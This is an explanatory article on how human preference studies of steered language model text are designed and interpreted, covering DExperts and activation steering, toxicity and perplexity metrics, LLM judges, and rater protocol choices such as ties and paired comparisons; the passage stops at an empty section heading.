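# Human preference studies of steered language model text: how they are run and how far they can be trusted

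## Steered continuations and the ways of scoring them

In a human preference study of steered text, people read two passages that language models generated from the same opening words and say which is less toxic, more fluent or better in some other respect. Researchers run these studies to compare intervention methods, which push a model towards or away from some property while it generates text. The property is very often toxicity, because models trained on web text sometimes produce insults and slurs that nobody asked for. Sentiment and topic are other common targets.

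A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The software draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. A steered continuation is one that the model writes with an intervention switched on. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a good controlled continuation as one that follows naturally from the prompt and has the wanted attribute but not the unwanted one. Continuations in this line of work are short, and those in *DEXPERTS* stop at 20 tokens, about one sentence.

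### Two places to intervene

One family of methods leaves the inside of the model alone and changes the next-token probabilities. DExperts, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, does this with two helper models. Both are copies of the language model GPT-2 with extra training on internet comments. The "expert" trained on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, the "anti-expert" on comments that at least half of the annotators had. At every step the base model and both helpers process the same text so far, and the next token comes from the distribution

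P̃ = softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is positive for tokens that the expert favours more than the anti-expert does, and negative for tokens that are more typical of toxic comments. Where the two helpers agree, the difference is close to zero and the base model's preference stands. The number α is the steering strength. An equivalent way to write the formula makes its effect on a single token w easier to see:

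P̃(w) ∝ P(w) × ( P⁺(w) / P⁻(w) )^α

If the expert gives a word probability 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is 1/4. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the word keeps (1/4)² = 1/16 of its original weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With α = 0, nothing changes. The method first discards tokens to which the base model gives very low probability, so the expert and anti-expert can only reorder plausible candidates.

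Other methods change the same probabilities in a different way. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, learn one matrix W and replace each output word embedding e (the vector the model uses to compute a token's logit) with e + εWe. The scalar ε has the same role as α.

The second family adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Between its layers a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, holds a long vector of numbers for each token, which every layer modifies in turn. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, ran a pair of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of a new prompt at that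 layer. With a pair about talking or not talking about weddings, the opening "I went up to my friend and said" led to a remark about a television episode on weddings. A single pair is a thin basis for a direction, and a common refinement is to average over many prompts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

h ← h + αv, with v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

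where h is the activation vector, μ⁺ is the mean activation over prompts that show the wanted property, and μ⁻ is the mean over prompts that lack it or show its opposite. Again α sets how hard the intervention pushes. The scales are not comparable across methods, though. An α of 2 in DExperts multiplies a difference of logits and an α of 2 here multiplies a vector whose length depends on the layer and the prompts, so the number means something only within one method on one model.

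### What steering strength does to a text

Take an invented case in which the aim is a cheerful text and the prompt is "The bus was late again, so".

- Too little strength: "we stood at the stop and grumbled about the timetable."
- Too much strength: "lovely happy the sunshine joy joy happy wonderful lovely happy"

The weakly steered text is good English but isn't cheerful. The strongly steered text has so many cheerful words that it barely forms a sentence. At an intermediate strength, the model might produce "we bought coffee and ended up laughing about it", and finding that range of strengths is a large part of using any of these methods.

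Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical account of why such a region should exist. In their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows. Tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, so there is a range of α in which the target words become more likely while the rest become less likely. At still larger α, nearly all the probability falls on a handful of tokens, which is the "joy joy happy" regime. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to treat a concept as a fixed set of words that overlaps with no other concept, as their theory does, but they also checked its predictions on eleven actual language models. The theory also implies that the peak occurs at a different α for different prompts, which makes it hard to choose a single setting.

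Experiments agree that strong steering reduces fluency, but they agree less about how it affects the target property. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 over a range of personas. The intended trait grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that the target score kept rising with the coefficient, while fluency dropped at the high end. The results may differ because of the range of coefficients each study tested and how its automatic scorer treated incoherent text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and baselines on two models and found that the intended effect and side effects generally grow together. In this comparison, any activation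 method that expressed the target more strongly than a well-written instruction in the prompt also did more overall damage.

A method's toxicity and fluency scores apply only to the steering strength at which they were measured. Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 after examining the trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

### Toxicity scores and RealToxicityPrompts

Researchers use a classifier to score thousands of continuations, and in most of this literature it is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score T between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study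 the service, 61 of which relied on it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, interpret a score of 0.7 as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real collection of text. On their account, the score reflects the classifier's confidence under an assumed even split, and does not directly measure how severe the text is or how many readers would object to it. It seems safest to use the score to rank texts and to treat the usual 0.5 cutoff as a convention.

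Gehman and colleagues also built RealToxicityPrompts, the standard set of prompts. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of toxicity score in a large corpus of English web pages, split each sentence in half, and used the first half as the prompt. The set holds about 100,000 prompts, averaging just under 12 tokens, and about 22,000 of them count as toxic at the 0.5 threshold. The non-toxic prompts matter more for steering research because researchers can use them to test whether a model turns offensive after an innocent opening. Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on a random 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts.

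Two summary measures come from the same paper. The model writes k continuations for each of N prompts, usually with k = 25, and the classifier scores them all. Writing T(i, j) for the score of continuation j of prompt i:

average maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ T(i, j)

toxicity probability = the share of the N prompts for which maxⱼ T(i, j) ≥ 0.5

If the worst continuation of one prompt scores 0.62 and the worst of another scores 0.30, the average maximum toxicity over the two is 0.46 and the toxicity probability is 0.5. Both measures use only the worst of 25 continuations per prompt, so they suit a developer worried about rare bad outputs but can mislead a reader about typical ones. Unsteered GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 0.520 on the prompts that Liu and colleagues used. If every prompt were equally risky and the 25 draws were independent, about 2.9% of single continuations would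 score at or above the threshold, because 1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁵ ≈ 0.52. For DExperts, which has a toxicity probability of 0.128, the share would be about 0.55%. The true shares are higher because prompts differ in risk, but the difference can't be calculated from the published averages. Still, a person who compares one random continuation from each model may well see two harmless texts.

### Perplexity

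Fluency is harder to define, and the usual stand-in for it is perplexity. A reference language model, not necessarily the one that wrote the text, goes through the continuation and assigns each token a probability pₜ given everything before it. For a continuation of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ )

which is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 1.386 and 2.079, which sum to 5.545. The mean is 1.386, and exp(1.386) = 4. On average the reference model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values count as more fluent.

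If the last token is instead a bizarre one with probability 0.0005, the perplexity jumps from 4 to about 15.9, though the other three tokens are unchanged. A few extreme continuations can likewise raise the average over many. Liu and colleagues steered sentiment with PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradients to adjust a model's hidden representations. Its mean perplexity was above 140, which they traced to occasional continuations with extremely high values.

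Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model they steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the same model it steered, but with the steering turned off, so its perplexity measures how far the text has moved from what that model would ordinarily write. The result also depends on how the model splits text into tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*. Perplexities from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Han and colleagues name GPT-2 Large as their scoring model, yet the DExperts perplexities in their table are identical to those Liu and colleagues obtained with GPT-2 XL.

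The three measures can at least be compared within a single study. Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic web text, while GeDi reweights next-token probabilities using a second model that has learned toxic and non-toxic text as separate classes.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
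| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

DExperts has the lowest toxicity in the table, at a perplexity close to that of PPLM and DAPT. GeDi also cuts toxicity substantially, but its perplexity is more than twice that of the unsteered model. The table doesn't show whether readers would notice the increase in perplexity from 25 to 32, or mind the increase to 60.

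### Preference judgements and LLM judges

In a preference judgement, one person answers one question about a pair of continuations by choosing A, B or a tie. "Which is less toxic?" and "Which is more fluent?" are separate questions, and a text can win on one and lose on the other, as the two bus-stop sentences would. Liu and colleagues collected such judgements from crowd workers, and Han and colleagues later modelled their human evaluation on that study.

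Many recent papers use a language model instead of a human rater. This LLM judge receives a text and written criteria, and returns a rating or a choice. Yang and colleagues use a judge that gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept, for its relevance to the instruction and for its fluency. They combine the three scores as a harmonic mean, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any score makes the result zero. Separate scores address two problems reported in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods. A judge given one all-in-one question usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction, and without a fluency score a model could do well by producing on-topic fragments that make no sense to a human. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses separate judge calls for the concept and for text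 quality, and tells the judge to rate only the continuation and ignore the prompt.

Automatic scoring is cheaper and faster than asking people, but studies still ask people because steering is meant to change how readers receive a text. Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity depends on whether a text makes a reader leave the discussion. The toxicity score is a model's prediction of that reaction, learned from comments on Wikipedia and news sites, and Liu and colleagues said they ran a human evaluation because such classifiers are known to be inaccurate. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that when three of its authors labelled small samples by hand, their judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written documents but only 80% of GPT-2's continuations, the kind of text that steering studies score. Perplexity is even less direct, since it measures how poorly another language model predicts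 the text. An LLM judge comes closer in form because it can answer the same question as a person, but its answer is still an estimate of what a person would have said.

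## Choosing what raters are asked and how they may answer

The human evaluation that Liu and colleagues ran in 2021 has become a template for later studies, including Han and colleagues'. *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reused Liu and colleagues' three questions to test a training method that makes toxic replies less probable. Anyone planning a new study can copy the evaluation too, but several of the decisions behind it affect the result: how many questions to ask, how to word them, whether to show texts in pairs, and whether to let people answer that two texts are equal.

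### The DExperts protocol

Liu and colleagues drew 120 prompts at random from their 10,000 non-toxic ones. They compared DExperts with unsteered GPT-2 Large, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. For each prompt and each of these four pairings, they sampled two continuations from DExperts and two from the other method, which gave two pairs of texts:

120 prompts × 4 pairings × 2 pairs = 960 comparisons

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, judged each comparison. They chose which continuation was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, and for each question they could instead rate the two as equal. The paper defines a topical continuation as one that is natural and relevant and follows logically from the prompt. The study collected 2,880 answers per question, or 720 for each pairing.

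Liu and colleagues published the results as a bar chart. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in *ReproHum #0927-3* and gave the original shares as numbers. The last column below is the win difference, the share of judgements favouring DExperts minus the share favouring the other method, with ties counted in the total.

| Question | Compared with | DExperts | Equal | Other method | Win difference (points) |
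|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | GPT-2 | 21% | 69% | 11% | +10 |
| | DAPT | 18% | 67% | 15% | +3 |
| | PPLM | 23% | 62% | 14% | +9 |
| | GeDi | 20% | 64% | 16% | +4 |
| More fluent | GPT-2 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| | DAPT | 26% | 39% | 35% | −9 |
| | PPLM | 37% | 33% | 31% | +6 |
| | GeDi | 36% | 35% | 28% | +8 |
| More topical | GPT-2 | 28% | 41% | 30% | −2 |
| | DAPT | 26% | 43% | 31% | −5 |
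| | PPLM | 33% | 37% | 30% | +3 |
| | GeDi | 35% | 37% | 28% | +7 |

Some rows add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding.

On toxicity, raters called the two texts equal far more often than they gave any other answer. Liu and colleagues wrote that raters found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 "10% more often than the other way around", meaning a difference of 10 percentage points over all judgements. Among raters who saw a difference, DExperts was judged less toxic almost twice as often as GPT-2. Its leads over DAPT and GeDi are only 3 and 4 points, which are too small to rely on without a confidence interval. In the text, Liu and colleagues emphasise that DExperts was less toxic than every alternative and as fluent as GPT-2, but they don't discuss its 9-point loss to DAPT on fluency.

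### Separate questions or one overall preference

All three are attribute questions, meaning each asks about one property of the texts. A cheaper study would ask only which continuation is better. The answer would mix how the texts differ with how much the rater cares about each difference, although the question sounds closer to what a developer wants to know.

Suppose that in every pair method A's text is less toxic and method B's is more fluent, and that all raters agree on both points. The share of raters who prefer A overall is then the share who care more about toxicity than about fluency. A group of schoolteachers might give A 70% and a group of fiction editors 40%, so the result would reflect the raters' priorities more than the quality of the methods.

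A compound question such as "Which continuation is less toxic and more fluent?" has no truthful answer for a rater who finds A less toxic and B more fluent. Some raters will pick A, some will pick B, and some will call it a tie, and the analyst can't tell afterwards why. If A wins 60 of 100 such judgements, it may have been less toxic in those 60 pairs and equally fluent throughout, or more fluent in those 60 and no less toxic in any. In the second case, the study would report success for a detoxification method that had failed.

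Liu and colleagues' second human evaluation, on sentiment, shows what separate questions can reveal. They kept the fluency and topicality questions and replaced "less toxic" with a question about which text better achieved the desired sentiment. The 1,200 comparisons covered five rivals to DExperts and used 30 positive, 30 negative and 30 neutral prompts. When the task was to continue a positive prompt in a negative tone, raters chose DExperts on sentiment 62–78% of the time against four of the five. The fifth, GeDi, came close to DExperts on sentiment but did much worse on fluency and topicality, a difference the sentiment question alone would have missed.

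An overall question is still useful because attribute answers don't show how readers would trade one property against another. For example, DExperts was 3 points ahead of DAPT on toxicity, but 9 behind on fluency and 5 behind on topicality, and those results don't determine which text a reader would prefer overall. A researcher who needs to know can ask an overall question after the attribute questions and use the attribute answers to interpret the response. That response will still depend on who the raters are, so an overall question seems a poor choice for the only question in a study.

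### Overlapping definitions and spillover

Attribute questions can be compound too. Zheng and colleagues described the less toxic text as "less offensive or biased", the more fluent text as more grammatically correct and coherent, and the more topical text as more natural, relevant and logical. The last two descriptions seem to overlap, since it is hard to imagine a logical text that is not coherent, and "natural" could mean either good grammar or a good fit with the prompt.

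Three invented continuations of "The bus was late again, so" show where the line between fluency and topicality becomes unclear:

- "the delegations signed the treaty in the spring."
- "we waits at stop and the feet was cold."
- "we arrived at work an hour early."

Most raters could tell that the treaty sentence is fluent but off topic, and that the one about cold feet is on topic but ungrammatical. The last sentence is grammatical and stays with the subject, but it makes no sense after the prompt. It loses only on topicality if fluency means grammar, but it loses on both questions if fluency includes coherence, as in Zheng and colleagues' wording. In that case, a single defect counts twice against the method that produced the sentence.

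The DExperts results are consistent with overlap between the fluency and topicality questions. DExperts trailed DAPT on both, led PPLM and GeDi on both, and was roughly level with GPT-2 on both. Methods that damage grammar may also tend to drift off the prompt's topic, or raters may have answered nearly the same question twice. Separating these explanations would require each rater's individual answers, not just the published shares. Before the main study, a researcher can check the wording by giving a few people pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the treaty sentence beside a sensible continuation, and seeing whether they rate the two as equally fluent. One repeat of the DExperts study changed the definition of fluency it gave raters.

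Even with good definitions, the answer to one question can influence the answer to another, which is called spillover. A person who has just marked a text as offensive may be less willing to call it well written. González-Corbelle and colleagues put each comparison on one page, with the prompt and both continuations at the top and the three questions below in random order. They also shuffled the answer options and required raters to answer every question before proceeding. Random order keeps the fluency question from always following the toxicity question, which spreads any influence across the questions. It doesn't remove the influence, because raters can see all three questions from the start.

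Showing one question at a time goes further, and a 2026 human study built on AxBench did this. Raters can't look ahead, though they still remember their earlier answers. The strictest arrangement gives each question to different people. With three raters per question, this would have tripled the reading in the DExperts study, from 2,880 separate readings of a pair to 8,640. A slur in the text could still affect how someone judges its fluency, but the wording of another question would no longer draw attention to it.

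### Pairs or individual ratings

Raters find it easier to say which of two texts reads better than to decide how good one text is, and a strict rater is equally strict with both. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) nevertheless started with pairwise comparisons in *PREADD* and then abandoned them.

Their method computes next-token probabilities twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added sentence announcing that the text is offensive. It then pushes the probabilities away from the second version. They applied it to OPT-6.7B, an openly available language model, and for the human evaluation they used the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. A pilot of 100 comparisons against the unsteered model gave these shares:

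| Question | Unsteered model better | PREADD better | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 30% | 43% | 27% |
| Fluency | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Relevance to the prompt | 42% | 31% | 27% |

When Pei and colleagues inspected the judgements, they found many pairs in which one text was much less toxic and only slightly less fluent or relevant. That text won on toxicity but lost on fluency and relevance, and a narrow loss counted as much as a wide one. They thought raters would have judged many of the losing texts reasonably fluent if they had seen them alone.

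The main study used 400 continuations from each method, and workers on the platform Surge AI labeled every text separately as non-toxic or not, fluent or not, and on-topic or not.

| Judged to be | Unsteered model | PREADD |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Fluent | 61.5% | 56.5% |
| Relevant | 55.5% | 60.0% |

PREADD was less toxic and somewhat less fluent in both formats. On relevance it went from 11 points behind to 4.5 points ahead. Chance could explain that, since an 11-point gap in 100 judgements is weak evidence. But the two formats can disagree even when chance plays no part. For example, if an unsteered model scores 8 out of 10 for relevance on six prompts and 2 on another four, while a steered model scores 7 on all ten, the unsteered model wins six of the ten paired comparisons. If a text needs a 5 to count as relevant, however, 60% of the unsteered texts pass and 100%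 of the steered texts do.

Pei and colleagues called the paired method "somewhat flawed", but it may be fairer to say that it didn't measure what they were interested in. Raters said which text was more fluent, while the researchers wanted to know whether the steered text was still fluent enough. A paired comparison might well suit someone choosing between two finished methods. The researchers changed the format after a pilot in which PREADD lost on two of three questions. Changing a measure after seeing unwelcome results can lead researchers towards a favourable one without their intending it. Pei and colleagues published the pilot numbers and their reasons for the change, so readers can judge it.

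They could also have kept the pairs and let raters choose between degrees, such as "slightly more fluent" and "much more fluent". That would have dealt with their complaint directly, because raters could have marked a narrow loss as narrow.

Individual labels depend on how strict each rater is. The bar in this study seems to have been high, since the unsteered model failed on fluency in 38.5% of cases. Stricter or more lenient raters would change all the percentages, and if different people label the two methods' texts, a difference in strictness can look like a difference between methods. Pei and colleagues told workers to treat each label independently and to disregard the toxicity of the prompt. The second instruction was important because the prompts were so offensive. But the form had three tick boxes for each text, and an empty box could mean that the text was toxic or that the worker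 had skipped the question. Two explicit buttons, "toxic" and "not toxic", avoid this ambiguity.

A rating scale keeps more detail than a yes or no. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, asked three annotators to score 100 texts per task from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) on relevance, fluency and topicality, and averaged the 300 scores. In the sentiment task, DExperts averaged 3.02 on fluency, GeDi 2.60 and their own method 3.96. Scales save work when there are many methods to compare. The sentiment table has eight rows, and comparing every pair of methods would take 28 pairings. But an average of 3 can come from texts that are all mediocre or from a mixture of excellent and unreadable ones. It is also hard to say what the 0.42 gap between DExperts and GeDi would mean to a reader.

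The same scale name can also mean different things in different papers. Zhong and colleagues use "relevance" for how well the text achieves the desired attribute, such as a positive tone, and "topicality" for how well it fits the prompt. PREADD uses "relevance" for fit with the prompt, so the relevance scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Ties and forced choices

A researcher who shows raters pairs of texts has to decide whether they may call the two equal. That decision, and how the researcher counts ties, can greatly change the reported result even when the raters' opinions are the same. Suppose 100 people compare a text from method A with one from method B, and 24 think A's is less toxic, 12 think B's is, and 64 see no difference.

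| How answers are collected and counted | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ties allowed, shares of all answers | 24% | 12% |
| Ties allowed, then left out | 67% | 33% |
| Forced choice, undecided raters split evenly | 56% | 44% |
| Forced choice, three in four undecided raters pick B because it reads better | 40% | 60% |

The raters' views of the toxicity are the same in every row, yet a report could truthfully state that A won 24%, 67% or 56% of the time, and in the last row A loses. Raters who must choose but see no difference in toxicity will choose on some other basis. If they choose by fluency, the answers to the toxicity question partly measure fluency. A may also gain or lose if undecided raters tend to click the option on the left and the researcher has not shuffled the order.

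The published DExperts result against GPT-2 also depends on how ties are counted. With ties reported separately, DExperts wins 21% of judgements and GPT-2 wins 11%. DExperts' share rises to about 66% if ties are left out, and to about 55% if each tie counts as half a win for each side. The 66% covers only the third or so of judgements in which a rater saw a difference, so it can make the overall preference look stronger than it was.

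It can be reasonable to make raters choose between two texts rather than allow ties. A tie is the easiest answer, and a tired rater can use it to avoid reading closely. Raters also differ in how large a difference must be before they report it, so the share of ties partly reflects their habits. A forced choice can reveal faint preferences that a tie option would hide. It works best when the two texts nearly always differ in the property being judged, as a lightly steered and a heavily steered text would in fluency.

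Raters should not be forced to choose the more toxic text when the prompts are non-toxic, because both texts in a pair are often harmless. In the DExperts study, raters called 62% to 69% of the pairs equal on toxicity. If they had been forced to choose, most answers would probably have come from raters with no view on which text was more toxic. Even if those answers had split evenly, they would have added random noise and no information about toxicity.

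It is therefore usually better to allow ties and publish all three shares, from which a reader can calculate any of the other figures. The tie option usually combines outcomes that could be recorded separately. González-Corbelle and colleagues labelled it "equally good/bad", which covers both two harmless texts and two vile ones, although these are opposite outcomes for a developer. Splitting the option into "neither is toxic" and "both are equally toxic" would distinguish them and add only one button.

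### Readers of snippets and users of a system

The raters in all these studies read isolated fragments. They didn't write the prompt, didn't want anything from the model and couldn't reply to it. This is reasonable for rating toxicity, since an insult can offend any reader. It works less well when the right text depends on who is asking. For example, a stranger can judge which of two restaurant suggestions is more luxurious, but not which one suits the person who asked.

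Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, studied people who used a steered model for their own purposes. They took Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and added steering vectors for four preferences, including budget against luxury and touristy against hipster. They recruited 14 participants in the United States and Canada, and each of them used four chatbots. One was the plain model, which people could influence only through what they wrote. The other three set the steering strength in different ways:

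- "Select" had a slider that the user could move at any time.
- "Calibrate" showed pairs of answers before the conversation and worked out a setting from the user's choices.
- "Learn" adjusted the strength in the background when the user's messages expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

Participants first rated their own preferences from 1 to 10. They then used a different chatbot for each of four tasks: choosing gifts, a holiday, a restaurant and recipes. Each conversation ended when the participant was satisfied or after five minutes. Bo and colleagues randomised the order of the chatbots and balanced which chatbot went with which task. Afterwards participants rated each chatbot on seven-point scales for how likely they were to use it again, how satisfied they were, how much control they felt they had, and how well they expected it to remember their preferences. An interview followed.

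Ratings on the main satisfaction measures (likelihood of use, satisfaction and control) did not differ significantly between the plain chatbot and any steered version. But participants expected all three steered versions to remember their preferences better than the plain one.

Steering did better on an automatic measure. Bo and colleagues compared each reply with Yelp reviews typical of either end of a preference, such as reviews of cheap and expensive places, and checked whether the reply leaned towards the participant's stated preference. The correlation was 0.59 for Calibrate, 0.46 for Select, 0.26 for Learn and 0.11 for the plain chatbot. The last two were not statistically significant. These figures appear to pool many replies from the same 14 people, which makes them less certain than they would be if each reply came from a different person. Participants did not report being more satisfied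 with the steered replies, even though those replies matched their stated preferences better on this measure.

With only 14 participants, the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction is weak evidence that there was none. Because the prototypes were rough, Bo and colleagues also asked participants to focus in the interviews on how they interacted with each chatbot rather than on the quality of its personalisation. They describe the plain chatbot as a relatively weak baseline, since it offered no help with writing a prompt. Every participant gave their highest likelihood-of-use rating to a steered chatbot, but there were three of those and only one plain chatbot. The chatbots carried no names, but participants would still notice a slider on the screen, whereas a rater reading two anonymous snippets may not know that either was steered.

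A study of users can capture how people respond when steering goes wrong. Calibrate chose a strong budget setting for one participant who wanted something more expensive, and the participant kept asking for "reputable or designer options" to counteract it. Across all participants, Calibrate's steering strength had almost no correlation with what its replies expressed (0.04), probably because people corrected for settings they disliked. Raters shown only one of those replies could have judged how luxurious it was, but they would not have known how many times the user had to ask.

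## Choosing the prompts, the continuations and the steering strengths to compare

The choice of texts shown to raters can decide which method wins. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022) scored continuations of toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. They compared earlier methods with their own, ADLM, which adds a trained layer to GPT-2 to separate toxic from non-toxic text in the model's internal representations.

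| Method | Toxicity probability after toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GeDi | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| DExperts | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ADLM | 0.12 | 0.04 |

By classifier scores, GeDi beats DExperts after toxic prompts but loses to it after non-toxic ones. A human study could easily show the same reversal, even with careful raters.

(The appendix to the paper defines toxicity probability as the share of the 25 continuations that are toxic. The usual definition, at least one toxic text in 25, fits the numbers better, since 0.48 is close to the 0.520 that Liu and colleagues measured that way.)

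### Too few toxic texts to compare

Non-toxic prompts rarely lead to anything toxic. If all prompts are alike, only about 2.9% of GPT-2's single continuations and 0.55% of DExperts' reach the toxicity threshold. Liu and colleagues showed raters 240 pairs for each pairing of methods, so the expected numbers of toxic texts are

GPT-2: 240 × 0.029 ≈ 7

DExperts: 240 × 0.0055 ≈ 1.3

In the other 230 or so pairs, both texts score below the threshold, and "equal" is often the correct answer. The number of toxic texts also depends on chance. Another random draw of 240 pairs could contain 3 toxic GPT-2 texts or 11, and about a quarter of such draws would contain no toxic DExperts texts.

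The figures of 2.9% and 0.55% are lower bounds, because real prompts differ in how likely they are to lead to toxic text. If a prompt leads to a toxic text with probability p, the chance of at least one in 25 is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. Raising p from 1% to 2% raises that chance from 22% to 40%, but raising p from 20% to 21% barely changes it, because it is already above 99%. Very risky prompts therefore produce many toxic texts but add little more to the toxicity probability. Suppose that 60% of prompts have a risk of 1% and the other 40% have a risk of 12.7%. The toxicity probability is still 0.52, but 5.7% of single continuations are now toxic, or about 14 in 240.

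Even so, toxic texts are too rare to explain everything the raters reported. At the lower bounds, GPT-2 has five or six more than DExperts. If every rater spotted every one, the difference in win rates would be a little over 2 points, but the study found 10. Guessing can't account for the rest, since random guesses favour both sides equally. Either the prompts were very unequal, or raters were also responding to milder differences, such as crude or suggestive wording that scores below 0.5. The second explanation seems more worth checking, which a researcher could do by comparing the toxicity scores of the texts in each pair that raters didn't mark "equal".

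Smaller studies are likely to include even fewer toxic texts. Han and colleagues had four students compare 50 of their method's continuations with GPT-2's. By the same arithmetic, one or two of the GPT-2 texts would be toxic, and the students rated 56.5% of the comparisons equal on toxicity. Kwak and colleagues recruited 45 raters but used only 20 prompts, half of them toxic on average, with one random continuation per method. The lower bound on the expected number of toxic DExperts texts is then about 0.2 for the whole study. Each question received 2,700 ratings, but these covered only 60 texts, so a single slur in one text would have counted 45 times. More raters can't make up for too few texts, and the analysis has to allow for judgements that share a prompt.

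### Risky prompts and worst samples

One remedy is to include more risky prompts. By Kwak and colleagues' figures, 240 toxic prompts would yield at least 20 toxic texts from GPT-2 and 4 from DExperts, compared with 6 and 1 from non-toxic prompts. This gives raters more toxic texts to compare, but the average result no longer describes ordinary use.

Reweighting can correct the average. Suppose 5% of prompts in actual use are risky, and a study uses 120 risky and 120 ordinary ones. The steered model leads by 30 points on the risky prompts and by 4 on the ordinary ones. The plain average is 17 points, but the average for actual use is

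0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.3 points

After reweighting, the ordinary prompts count for 95% of the result but supply only half of the data. If answers vary equally in both groups, the margin of error is about a third wider than it would be with 240 prompts drawn as they occur in use. It widens less when ordinary pairs nearly always tie, because their answers vary less. Reweighting also requires the true share of risky prompts, which a researcher often has to guess. Raters also have to read more abuse, which is hard on them.

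Researchers sometimes identify difficult prompts by checking how the unsteered model continues them. To choose their sentiment prompts, Liu and colleagues generated 25 GPT-2 continuations of each candidate and counted a prompt as negative if a classifier labelled all 25 negative, as positive if it labelled at least 24 positive, and as neutral if it labelled 12 or 13 positive. In their results, GPT-2 produces 0.00% positive continuations on the negative prompts. These are presumably the same continuations they used to choose the prompts, because thousands of new samples would include a few positive ones. If a researcher picks prompts on which the baseline did badly and then scores it on those same outputs, every method compared with it looks better than it should. Generating new continuations after choosing the prompts avoids this.

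Another remedy is to keep the ordinary prompts, generate k new continuations from each method for every pair, and show raters the one from each method that a classifier ranks as most toxic. With k = 25, 52% of the GPT-2 texts shown and 12.8% of the DExperts texts would reach the threshold. In 240 pairs, that is about 125 toxic texts from GPT-2 and 31 from DExperts, so there should be far fewer ties.

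A comparison of worst samples describes rare failures, so a 40-point lead on them would not mean that users notice a 40-point difference in daily use. Mistakes by the classifier that picks the samples also affect the human study. Liu and colleagues note that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities, so some of the "worst" texts would be harmless. Raters might never see an insult in polite vocabulary, which is a problem if the study was meant to check the classifier. Worst samples are also a poor basis for questions about fluency, so a study that uses them for toxicity should judge fluency on random samples.

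Every method must generate the same number of continuations per prompt, because the worst text in a larger batch is usually worse. Kwak and colleagues generated 10 per prompt with PPLM, which is slow, and 25 with the other methods. Unsteered GPT-2's toxicity probability would fall from 0.52 to about 0.25 if it were measured over 10 continuations instead of 25, with no change in the model.

### Random, informed and hand-picked texts

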